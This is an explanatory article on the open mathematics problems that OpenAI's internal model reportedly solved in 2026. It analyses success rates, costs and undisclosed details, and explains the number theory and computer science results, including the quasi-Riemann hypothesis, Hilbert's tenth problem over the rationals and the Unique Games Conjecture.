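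The similar method is weak evidence that OpenAI used their drafts, because both teams built on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have to rely on the company's account of what was in it. Axios points out that this matters to any researcher deciding whether to put an unpublished discovery into an AI company's tools.

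The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics but raised questions about authorship, credit and access to such tools. While the rumors were circulating, Tao had complained that AI companies rarely publish their models' failed attempts, which often give mathematicians ideas for other problems. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published a joint declaration against using famous problems as benchmarks.

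### From 100 problems to 372 results

On 21 September, 24 days after training began, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the post introducing that group, that the model had also resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics". It added that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians. Leech and colleagues give a success rate of 45% for an earlier announcement, compared with 372 out of about 4,000 problems (about 9%) in October.

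According to the Developpez article, mathematicians were angry again before the papers came out, because OpenAI had announced hundreds of discoveries without publishing the work behind them. OpenAI said it planned to put the results on GitHub, which Developpez took as a sign that the company was ignoring the advice from August.

The October announcement links the phrase "internal frontier model" to the Navier–Stokes post, so the results came from the same model, though perhaps from later versions of it. OpenAI said in September that the model had "resolved" more than 100 problems, and the comparable October figure is the roughly 234 full solutions among the 372 results. If "more than 100" meant not much more than 100, the number had roughly doubled in two weeks. Some of the best-known results may not have been in the September count, since the manuscripts on the Unique Games Conjecture and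 the quasi-Riemann hypothesis are dated later.

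## How were the results produced, and how often did the model fail?

For most of the October results, OpenAI posed a problem in one prompt, and one agent worked on it without further instructions. If the attempt succeeded, the proof became a manuscript in the repository. Formalization was a separate step, and many manuscripts went online without it.

It isn't clear exactly how many results fit this description. Dent writes that "most" do, while Slashdot says "almost all". The known exception is the 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledges in the repository that this result did not come from its standard procedure. They infer that it needed far more computing than usual. That is plausible, but OpenAI could also have used several agents, follow-up prompts or help from a person.

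### What "one prompt, one agent" leaves open

A prompt can be a single sentence stating the problem, or it can include a plan of attack and relevant papers. Some of the agents probably started with more than the problem itself. Four other manuscripts in the release cite the result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the one on Hilbert's problem for fractions depends on two others. These papers were unpublished, so an agent that knew only the published literature could not have cited them. OpenAI may have put earlier results into some prompts or let agents look them up, or someone may have connected the papers afterwards.

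The phrase also doesn't rule out repeated attempts. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a company can give the same prompt to twenty fresh agents and keep the one proof that works. That proof would still have come from one prompt and one agent. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how many times the model tried each problem.

The company also does not explain there how it separated successes from failures. Language models can write convincing proofs that are wrong, so a person or another program has to reject the incorrect ones. Lean can do this where a complete formal proof exists, but 58% of the results had no such proof at release.

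Even with these gaps, the procedure was very different from the coordinated effort of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations. An agent working alone has to find its own mistakes, because no other agents criticize its argument or try a different approach. Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, wrote that this "would be a striking difference". The conditional is appropriate because outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how the agents worked.

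### Three hours of ChatGPT Pro

OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid service that can spend a long time on a hard question before it answers. This is a measure of computing rather than elapsed time, so an agent might have used the same amount in half an hour on many chips or over a day on a few.

Leech and colleagues convert the three hours into 1 to 20 million tokens, and then into $100 to $1,000 per result. They call the dollar figure "very very roughly" right, and they have good reason to be cautious. Over three hours, 1 million tokens is about 93 per second, but 20 million is about 1,850 per second, which would probably mean the model was generating many streams of text at once. The range also implies two different prices, $100 per million tokens at the bottom and $50 at the top. Nobody could look up the right price,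 because OpenAI was not selling the model.

By the lower estimate, the Navier–Stokes proof cost about $2 million, which would pay for 2,000 average results at $1,000 each or 20,000 at $100 each. Leech and colleagues conclude that OpenAI can't have used swarms of 10,000 agents this time.

This holds for the typical result, but some results could have taken much longer than the average. At three hours each, 372 results add up to 1,116 hours. If the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis had taken 500 of those hours, the other 371 results would have averaged only about 1.7. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say whether the average includes that proof. The announcement also refers to "the average result", which suggests that the company excluded failed attempts.

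### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI said it gave the model about 4,000 problems, TechSpot reported. With 372 successes, the success rate was about 9.3%. Counting only the roughly 234 full solutions, it was about 5.9%, or one problem in 17.

Neither number in this division is exact. The success rate would be 10.6% if "about 4,000" meant 3,500, and 8.3% if it meant 4,500. Result families also don't correspond exactly to problems, and the rate could fall if mathematicians find errors that nobody can repair. Even with these uncertainties, the model failed on about nine problems out of ten.

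The model failed 3,628 times and succeeded 372 times, or 9.75 failures for every success. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, each success took 4,000 / 372 = 10.75 times the average for one attempt, once failures are included. That is about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or between $1,075 and $10,750 on the estimate by Leech and colleagues. For each full solution, the same calculation gives about $1,700 to $17,100.

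Failed attempts may well have used a different amount of computing from successful ones. An agent that finds a proof can stop, while one that doesn't may continue until it has used up its computing budget. If failed attempts took twice as much computing as successful ones, the factor would be 20.5 instead of 10.75. If many agents stopped early and the average failed attempt took half as much as a successful one, it would be 5.9.

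Three hours is the better measure of how hard it was for the model to find each proof it found. Anyone planning to run such a model on new problems needs the higher figure, because they can't know in advance which ones it will solve. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total. The whole October effort may therefore have cost about as much as the lower estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

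### Are 45% and 2% comparable rates?

Two other success rates have circulated, one much higher than 9.3% and one much lower.

Leech and colleagues give the higher figure, 45%, for an earlier OpenAI announcement, citing a post on X by Elliot Glazer. If it refers to the "more than 100" problems OpenAI reported in September, the model had attempted somewhat more than 220 by then.

The success rate could have dropped from 45% to 9.3% without the model getting worse if OpenAI started with a short list of promising problems and then moved on to a much longer and harder one. OpenAI hasn't explained how it chose either list, so this is only one possible explanation. If the 4,000 problems included those 220 and the 100 or so successes among them, the other 3,780 produced about 270 results, a rate of roughly 7%.

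The lower rate comes from a rumor about the ten results from August. In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, passed on hearsay from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get them (Persiflage, 2026). He tagged the post "Rumors" and wrote that he didn't know how much of an insider the source was. Calegari, who three weeks earlier had published a post titled "Look at everything that OpenAI failed to prove!", found the number believable but allowed for confirmation bias.

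On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated a success rate of about 2% from the rumor, so this figure doesn't count as a second source. A reader of Calegari's blog noted that OpenAI was also rumored to have plenty of unreleased results. If so, the ten were only some of its successes, and the true rate in August was higher than 2%. Calegari replied that he didn't know.

In August, OpenAI gave no count of its failures. Willison remarked on this at the time, since a price per solution means little without the number of problems the company spent money on and failed to solve. The October figure of 4,000 provides this information only for the October release.

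| Set of problems | Successes | Attempts | Rate | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| August | 10 | about 500 | 2% | Rumor reported by Persiflage |
| Earlier announcement, probably September | more than 100 | more than 220, inferred from the rate | 45% | Post on X cited by Leech and colleagues |
| October, all results | 372 | about 4,000 | 9.3% | OpenAI's figures |
| October, full solutions | about 234 | about 4,000 | 5.9% | OpenAI's figures |

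Even if all these figures were accurate, they would not show how quickly the models improved. Open problems vary widely in difficulty, so a company can raise or lower its success rate by changing which problems it includes. The October total also includes partial results, while the September one apparently does not.

OpenAI also used an earlier model in August, and may have used a different amount of computing per problem. More computing would probably raise either model's success rate. The October rate is therefore not an upper limit on what the internal model can do, especially since one of its most important results came from outside the standard procedure.

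### What the reasoning summaries contain

While a model works on a problem, it writes a long text, called the chain of thought, in which it tries out ideas, calculates and corrects itself. TechSpot describes the ten reasoning summaries as condensed versions of this text. OpenAI published the prompts alongside the summaries, so readers can compare what OpenAI asked, how the model proceeded and what it finally wrote.

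Such a summary has to leave out nearly everything. If the estimate of 1 to 20 million tokens is right, the full text for an average result would be at least as long as several novels. Most of that text may be of no interest, but someone reading only the summary can't tell whether it omits a failed approach that would have been useful elsewhere, or an idea the model took from a particular paper.

OpenAI had tried something similar in August. It published a 249-page paper, the Lean files, and the model's own accounts of how the ideas developed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Willison explains that the model used its unpublished reasoning to reconstruct "how the proof came together". An account written after the proof is finished can easily make the route look more direct than it was, and nobody outside the company can check these accounts against the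 original reasoning.

The October summaries are also limited because all ten describe successes. They may help a mathematician understand where a proof came from, but they contain nothing about the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed on.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The largest omission is the model itself, which OpenAI has not released. The company wrote in October that it was working to "responsibly release" it, but gave no date. Without access, outsiders can't repeat even the ten attempts for which they have the prompts. Repeating them would show how often the model finds a proof, which would change the estimate of what a result costs.

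The other 362 prompts are also missing. They would show how much help the model received, for example whether OpenAI told it which answer to expect. Such a hint matters most for counterexamples, because a mathematician who knows that a conjecture is false can stop trying to prove it. OpenAI has not published the full chain of thought for any of the results.

OpenAI published statistics on how many problems it attempted, but its announcement doesn't mention a list of the failures. With such a list, mathematicians could work out a success rate for each field, check whether the failures were mostly famous or obscure problems, and give the same problems to other models.

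## What did the number theory results prove?

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the spacing of the prime numbers can be. Its 199-page proof came from outside OpenAI's standard procedure. Another manuscript gives an argument that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and other mathematicians proved a stronger theorem about solutions in fractions, with a much shorter argument.

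### The zeta function and its zeros

For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which comes to π²/6, or about 1.645. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler found that the same function is also a product, with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2^s) × 1/(1 − 1/3^s) × 1/(1 − 1/5^s) × …

The factor for a prime p equals 1 + 1/p^s + 1/p^(2s) + …. Multiplying all the factors together gives each term 1/n^s exactly once, because every positive whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The sum over all these numbers therefore contains information about the primes.

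In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a value only when the real part of s is above 1, but there is only one way to extend the function smoothly to every other point except s = 1. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians know exactly where these zeros are, so they call them trivial. The **nontrivial zeros** all lie in the **critical strip**, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The lowest one above the real axis is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

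Riemann thought it very likely that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. He did not pursue a proof because his eight-page paper did not need one, according to the introduction of a recent paper that lists Claude as its author.

The zeros are symmetric about that line. A zero with real part 0.9 would have a matching zero at the same height with real part 0.1, so a theorem that rules out zeros near the right edge of the strip also rules them out near the left edge.

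### How the zeros affect the count of primes

The integral of 1/log t from 2 to x is a standard estimate of the number of primes below x. For x equal to one million, it gives about 130 more than the actual count of 78,498. The zeros of the zeta function determine how large this error can become as x grows.

The exact formula is simplest for a weighted count, usually written ψ(x), in which each prime p and each of its powers up to x counts as log p. Apart from a few small terms,

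ψ(x) = x − (the sum of x^ρ/ρ over all nontrivial zeros ρ).

The first term, x, is the prediction, and the sum is the error. If ρ = β + iγ, the size of x^ρ is x^β, while γ makes the term swing between positive and negative as x increases. Each zero therefore adds a wave to the count of primes, and its real part β determines how fast the wave grows. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually produce errors larger than x^0.89, wherever the other zeros were.

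Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in a strip of fixed width. The older zero-free regions narrow towards the line at 1 as the height increases, as Liu (2026) explains in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, so mathematicians could not prove that the error stays below even x^0.999999 for all large x.

OpenAI's theorem rules out zeros of ζ(s) with real part greater than 7/8, but not zeros with real part exactly 7/8. By symmetry, it also rules out zeros in the critical strip with real part less than 1/8, so a quarter of the strip is now known to contain no zeros. According to Leech and colleagues, it follows that the number of primes below x differs from the prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8).

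For x = 10^80, x^(7/8) is 10^70. If all the zeros were at 1/2, the error would be about x^(1/2), or 10^40. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms. There are about 5.4 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, so roughly the first seven digits of the prediction are correct if the error is 10^70, and about the first 37 if it is 10^40. The theorem has no practical use for small x. At one million, x^(7/8) is about 178,000, which is more than twice the number of primes below one million.

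### Dirichlet L-functions and Siegel zeros

The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like ζ(s) with coefficients that repeat after a fixed period q. The simplest example has q = 4:

1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

This function measures the balance between primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 and 13, and primes that leave remainder 3, such as 7 and 11. The functions for other values of q do the same for remainders after division by q. The 7/8 in the theorem is the same for every q, which matters because many arguments about primes need q to grow with x.

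For some of these functions, mathematicians could not even rule out a zero on the real axis very close to 1. A **Siegel zero** is a real zero whose distance from 1 is less than a small constant divided by log q. In 1935 Carl Ludwig Siegel proved a lower bound on this distance, but his proof gives no way to calculate the constant in the bound. Theorems that rely on his bound have the same limitation. For example, they might guarantee that a list is finite without giving a point at which a search for its members could stop.

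The 7/8 theorem rules out Siegel zeros, since it keeps real zeros at least 1/8 away from 1. The release also contains a much shorter proof of this, dated 1 October. Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, rewrote the shorter proof with explicit constants and found that the distance from 1 is at least 0.003/log q. At q = 10^10 that is about 0.00013, a much weaker bound than 1/8. The shorter proof is valuable mainly because it does not depend on the 199-page manuscript that proves the 7/8 theorem.

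If a Siegel zero existed for some large q, the coefficient of the L-function would be −1 for most primes. The proof uses a large determinant to construct a nonzero whole number that each of those primes divides many times over, so the number must be very large. But a direct estimate shows that, to leading order, its logarithm is at most 13/16 of what the divisibility requires. This contradiction rules out a Siegel zero for large q.

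Banks drafted the paper with Claude's help, then verified every line of the argument. Banks claims no originality for the underlying ideas and asks for independent scrutiny because the statement is so important.

### How the proof reaches 7/8

The reciprocal of an L-function, 1/L, becomes infinite wherever the L-function has a zero, so one way to show that there are no zeros to the right of some line is to show that 1/L stays finite there. OpenAI's proof, which Liu summarizes, does this by calculating one average in two ways.

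The average uses the coefficients of the cubic theta function, a highly symmetric function connected with cubes in arithmetic. The first calculation uses this symmetry to show that the average is small. The second uses Poisson summation, a standard way to turn one sum into another over frequencies, which gives a main term containing 1/L and many remaining terms. Since the average is small, the main term must also be small if the remaining terms are. The proof assumes that the zeros reach beyond 7/8 and derives a contradiction by using this comparison to show that 1/L stays finite slightly to the left of where the zeros were supposed to reach.

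The remaining terms are difficult because they involve other L-functions that might have bad zeros of their own. A bad zero would force certain finite sums to be large at the same time, so the proof needs a limit on how often that can happen. In this part of number theory, an inequality that gives such a limit is called a "sieve." Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI's manuscript proves a new sieve and describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

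The argument has to run twice. The first run shows only that there are no zeros beyond 11/12. The second uses that bound and adds selected prime factors to the average. In Liu's notation the new boundary is 11/12 − ℓ/4, where ℓ measures the total size of the added primes. Setting ℓ = 1/6 gives 7/8. A larger ℓ would lower the boundary further but introduce an extra error term.

The proof first establishes the 7/8 bound for all Hecke L-functions of finite order over the numbers a + b√−3, where a and b are fractions. Hecke L-functions are counterparts of Dirichlet L-functions for larger number systems. The proof then transfers the bound to Dirichlet L-functions and to zeta.

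Mathematicians had long expected such a result to need new concepts, but many of the ideas behind OpenAI's proof already existed. Roger Heath-Brown had developed a cubic large sieve and used it to bound sums of related quantities called cubic Gauss sums. Two decades later, Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł took up the subject, as an earlier Quanta Magazine article recounted. Dunn, now at Georgia Tech, called OpenAI's proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

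Radziwiłł called the implications "staggering" because, in a sense, most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker hypothesis. The exponents are worse, as with the 10^70 above, but arguments that require only some fixed gap between the zeros and the line at 1 work just as well. The practical effect is small. Leech and colleagues note that the theorem lets some algorithms run without random choices, but the random versions are already fast.

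In a blog post that Leech and colleagues quote, Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" and said nobody had imagined a proof of it that did not also prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to be true, but the theorem is surprising because they had not thought of it as something that could be proved separately, before the Riemann hypothesis.

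### What the Riemann hypothesis leaves of the result

On 20 November, six weeks after the release, Alpöge published a proof of the full hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), along with the extension to all Dirichlet L-functions.

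In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven share of zeta zeros on the middle line from 41.6% to 67.2%. That partial result did not limit how far the other zeros could be from the line. OpenAI's theorem did, but it did not show that any particular zero was on the line. The November proof implies both results, since it shows that every nontrivial zero is on the middle line, at real part 1/2. It also rules out Siegel zeros and reduces the error at x = 10^80 from about 10^70 to about 10^40.

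The November proof therefore soon superseded much of the follow-up work to the 7/8 theorem. On 10 October, Liu lowered the boundary to about 0.874957 and proved that OpenAI's estimates can't do better, however they are adjusted within that method. Sang (2026) used an additional estimate to reach 0.8748867 in *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. At x = 10^80, this makes the error only about 2% smaller than OpenAI's. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used the 7/8 theorem to improve an upper bound of 0.2 on a constant called Λ. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when Λ is at most 0. Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao had already proved that Λ is at least 0, so the November proof established that it equals 0.

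The result for Hecke L-functions may have remained the best known for longer. On 29 November, two preprints extended the Riemann hypothesis to the zeta functions of two large classes of number systems, totally real and CM fields, according to *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Neither class includes the system generated by the cube root of 2. The zeta function of that system is ζ(s) multiplied by one of the Hecke L-functions in OpenAI's theorem, so the theorem also excludes its zeros beyond 7/8. For cases like this, 7/8 or one of the slightly lower values may still be the best bound anyone has proved. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the method to other number systems and cites similar work from Axiom Math.

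The new sieve could also remain useful. The Riemann hypothesis gives information about each L-function separately, but it does not replace every inequality about many of them at once, especially when the sums have arbitrary coefficients. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's version will have such uses, but number theorists can look for them. Quanta reported in October that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

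### Hilbert's tenth problem, in whole numbers and in fractions

The equation x³ + y³ = 6 has a solution in fractions, x = 17/21 and y = 37/21, but none in whole numbers. A cube divided by 9 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8, and no two of those remainders add up to 6 or 15.

A computer can look for such solutions by trying one fraction after another. If a solution exists, the search will eventually find it. If none exists, the search never ends, so it can't show that there is no solution. In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a method that would always stop with the correct answer, yes or no. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals is the version for solutions in fractions.

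Matiyasevich's negative answer for whole numbers built on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Together they showed that every computer program that prints a list of whole numbers has a matching polynomial equation. The equation contains a number a, which you can choose, and it has a solution in whole numbers exactly when a is on the list. For the list of perfect squares, one such equation is a = y². Alan Turing's work in the 1930s had already implied that for some programs, no algorithm can decide which numbers will ever appear. The method Hilbert wanted would decide this, so it can't exist.

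### Why fractions were harder

The obvious plan for fractions was to reduce the new problem to the old one. Suppose there were a polynomial F such that, for any fraction x, the equation F(x, y₁, …, yₙ) = 0 has a solution in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. Mathematicians call this a Diophantine definition of the integers in the rationals. You could then ask whether x³ + y³ = 6 has a solution in whole numbers by asking whether

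(x³ + y³ − 6)² + F(x, u₁, …, uₙ)² + F(y, v₁, …, vₙ)² = 0

has a solution in fractions. A sum of squares is 0 only if every square is 0, so any solution would satisfy the original equation and would also force x and y to be whole numbers. The same trick works for every equation. An algorithm for fractions would then give one for whole numbers, which is impossible.

Nobody could find such an F. Robinson had defined the integers inside the rationals in 1949, but the definition used statements about all fractions as well as statements that some fraction exists. An equation can express only the second kind. In 2016 Jochen Koenigsmann came close with an equation that has a solution exactly when x is not an integer. According to Sun (2026), *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns*, later work reduced that equation to 7 unknowns.

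There was also a reason to think F might not exist. Barry Mazur had conjectured that the fractional solutions of any system of polynomial equations, together with the points they get arbitrarily close to, form only finitely many connected pieces. The solutions of F = 0 would form infinitely many, because their x-values would be exactly the whole numbers, which are separate from one another.

### How OpenAI's proof avoids the definition

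OpenAI's manuscript does not provide an F. It represents whole numbers by points on an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic curve with a rule for adding points. On the curve it uses, the relevant points are all multiples of a single point P, so 5P can stand for 5, and 2P + 3P = 5P corresponds to 2 + 3 = 5. Addition is therefore easy to express with equations, but multiplication is much harder.

Thanases Pheidas had proposed the main strategy long before, as Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) explain in *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*. The strategy combines a curve of this type with conditions about divisibility by primes. It also needs an equation that every whole number satisfies, but that a fraction can satisfy only if each prime in its denominator appears an even number of times. Kozachinskiy and colleagues call this condition the Pheidas predicate and write it as Φ, the first letter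 of Pheidas's name in Greek. OpenAI's manuscript also uses Φ but does not cite Pheidas.

OpenAI's proof departs from the usual plan in its last step. The proof shows how a program that could answer every question about solutions in fractions could be used to settle any question about solutions in whole numbers. No program can settle every question about solutions in whole numbers, so no program can answer every question about solutions in fractions.

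With a polynomial F, one question to the machine would always be enough. OpenAI's procedure asks finitely many questions in each case, with no fixed limit on the number, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of techniques in the October release. The procedure uses compactness, a theorem of logic that says if an infinite list of conditions contradicts itself, some finite part of the list already does. A contradiction must therefore show up after finitely many tests, though nobody can tell in advance how many. Because this approach never defines the integers by an equation, it is compatible with Mazur's conjecture.

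### The two manuscripts behind it

The proof also depends on one theorem from each of two other October manuscripts. The first, a "2-converse" theorem for elliptic curves, guarantees that certain curves have the points with fractional coordinates that the proof needs. The second concerns a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, which connects number theory with highly symmetric functions. The proof uses it to limit how large the numerators and denominators can be.

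Kozachinskiy and colleagues make these roles easier to understand by replacing the difficult steps with well-known conjectures. They replace the 2-converse with a standard conjecture that certain groups attached to elliptic curves are finite, and the size estimate with the abc conjecture. The abc conjecture implies that when a + b = c for whole numbers with no common factor, the product of the distinct primes dividing a, b and c is rarely much smaller than c. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. OpenAI's manuscript proves an exponentially weaker statement in the same direction, which is enough for its argument.

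They also assume Dickson's conjecture, which predicts that several simple expressions, such as n and n + 2, are prime at the same time infinitely often. OpenAI avoided this assumption by using a version of the Green–Tao theorem on evenly spaced primes. Kozachinskiy and colleagues could have done the same, but preferred a shorter paper. Their project began as an attempt to understand OpenAI's proof, and they used AI models for the details of the calculations.

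If either of the two supporting theorems had a serious error, OpenAI's proof would fail as written. Neither theorem had independent confirmation in October, and the main proof had no Lean version.

### Where the problem stands now

The answer to Hilbert's question over the rationals no longer depends on OpenAI's manuscripts. On 5 November two AI-generated preprints proposed a Diophantine definition of the integers, which OpenAI's proof had avoided. One relied on OpenAI's three papers being correct, while the other, by Elliot Glazer, was self-contained. Ashay Burungale then found a more accessible proof, now a joint paper with Manjul Bhargava.

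In *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, Bhargava and Burungale (2026) take inspiration from OpenAI's approach, including its comparison of an elliptic curve with a twin curve. But they get the points they need from a 2017 criterion by Tian, Yuan and Zhang, and the size estimate from a 2023 theorem by von Känel and Kret. Their proof takes about 16 pages and uses neither of OpenAI's supporting theorems.

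Their final step uses a simple fact about fractions. Suppose q = m/n in lowest terms, and q and some whole number k both lie in an interval shorter than 1/n. The difference q − k equals (m − kn)/n, so it is either 0 or at least 1/n in size. Since the interval is shorter than 1/n, the difference must be 0, so q is the whole number k. The size estimate makes it possible to express "shorter than 1/n" by equations in fractions without knowing n beforehand, which is the difficult part.

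In *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, dated 19 November 2026, Pasten and Vidaux wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI's proof was "yet to be verified". They considered it safe to assume that Burungale's proof was complete, and said several researchers were still checking Glazer's. Sun, by contrast, wrote simply that OpenAI proved the result. Both papers give the answer as no, and differ only on whether OpenAI's own argument has been checked enough to count as a proof.

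The later theorem is also stronger because it gives an actual polynomial condition for being a whole number. It therefore refutes Mazur's conjecture, which OpenAI's result did not address. Sun has since shown that 26 unknowns are enough for such a condition, compared with 221 in an earlier one, and that 16 would be enough if the abc conjecture is true.

OpenAI's supporting theorems still matter for some extensions. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) studies the same question for the number systems that include √2, √3 or √6, and one step uses OpenAI's 2-converse. Pasten and Vidaux cover every system formed by adding one square root to the fractions. They do not need the 2-converse, but they have to assume a version of the abc conjecture.

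## What did the computer science results prove?

Theoretical computer scientists mostly study problems that an algorithm can solve, unlike Hilbert's tenth problem, and ask how many steps or how much memory the algorithm needs. In October, OpenAI's internal model proved the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL. The second result means that any problem a computer can solve using random choices and very little memory can also be solved without random choices, still using very little memory. Other manuscripts gave ways to multiply whole numbers and compute Fourier transforms in slightly fewer than n log n steps, and in November OpenAI published a much stronger theorem about Fourier transforms.

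### What a unique game is

Let x, y and z each be 0, 1 or 2, and calculate modulo 3, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Now try to satisfy three equations:

x − y = 1,  y − z = 1,  x − z = 0

Adding the first two equations gives x − z = 2, which contradicts the third, so at most two of the three can hold. The values x = 2, y = 1 and z = 0 satisfy the first two.

A **unique game** is a list of constraints on pairs of unknowns, where choosing a value for one unknown in a pair leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. Every equation of the form x − y = c modulo k has this property. The word "game" comes from an equivalent description with two players who can't talk to each other. A referee picks a constraint, asks one player for x and the other for y, and the players win if their answers satisfy it.

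You can easily check whether all the constraints can hold at once. You pick a value for x, follow the constraints from one unknown to the next, and start again with another value if you reach a contradiction. If the constraints connect all the unknowns, you need at most k attempts. But this method doesn't work if even 1% of the constraints have to fail, because you don't know in advance which ones to ignore, and following a single bad constraint passes a wrong value on to everything after it.

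Khot's conjecture is that no clever method gets around this. For any small numbers ε and δ, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of game:

- games where some choice of values satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints
- games where no choice satisfies more than a share δ

If ε and δ are both 0.01, the algorithm only has to distinguish cases where 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from cases where only 1% can. k must then be at least 100, because choosing values at random satisfies 1/k of the constraints on average.

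A problem is **NP-hard** if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n³. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it, and the question is known as the P versus NP problem.

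OpenAI's manuscript proves the conjecture with a reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. According to the abstract in *OpenAI Math Collection*, the reduction quickly turns any formula into a unique game. If the formula has a solution, some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's constraints. If it has none, no choice satisfies more than a fraction δ of them. A fast program that could tell these two kinds of games apart would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SAT.

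In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a related theorem, which makes it NP-hard to distinguish games where half of the constraints can hold from games where almost none can. The new proof shows that the problem is still NP-hard when "half" is replaced with "nearly all".

On 11 September 2026, twelve days before the date on the manuscript, MIT professor Minzer began receiving messages about a rumor that OpenAI had a proof. Three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

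### Why 0.878 is the limit for Max-Cut

The **Max-Cut** problem is to split the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In a ring of five nodes, the best split cuts four of the five links. Finding the best split of a large network is NP-hard, so researchers look for fast algorithms that come close.

Putting each node in one of two groups at random cuts half of the links on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. They represent each node by an arrow from the center of a sphere, possibly in many dimensions, and use a fast optimization technique to point the arrows of linked nodes as far apart as possible. A random plane through the center then divides the arrows into two groups.

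If two linked arrows are at an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/180°. The optimization step gives the link between them a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, and these scores always add up to at least the number of links in the best cut. For the ring of five, linked arrows end up 144° apart, so the scores add up to about 4.52. The plane cuts 5 × 144/180 = 4 links, which is the best possible.

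The ratio of the separation rate to the score is lowest at about 134°, where the plane separates the arrows 74.2% of the time and the score is 84.5%. That ratio is 0.878, so on any network the method cuts on average at least 87.8% as many links as the best split. Nobody found a fast algorithm with a better guarantee, but without assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, researchers could prove only that guarantees above 16/17, or about 94.1%, are NP-hard to achieve.

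In the mid-2000s, Khot and three colleagues showed that the conjecture would close this gap. In outline, they replaced each unknown in a unique game with a table that has one entry for every string of k bits. If the unknown has its second possible value, each entry records the second bit of its string. For k = 3, the entries for 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111 are then 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. This very redundant way of writing one value is called the long code.

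Each entry becomes a node in a network, and a table of 0s and 1s splits the nodes into two groups. The links join strings that are nearly opposite, with each bit differing 84.5% of the time. Splitting the nodes by a single bit therefore cuts 84.5% of the links. Splitting them by majority vote, which groups strings by whether most of their bits are 1, cuts only about 74.2% when k is large. No other split that depends only slightly on each bit does noticeably better.

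So if a split cuts clearly more than 74.2% of the links, some bits must matter a lot, and those bits can be used to guess values for the unknowns in the original game. An algorithm with a better guarantee than 0.878 could therefore tell the two kinds of unique game apart. The percentages are the same as in Goemans and Williamson's method, so the limit on what algorithms can do exactly matches the guarantee of the best one already known.

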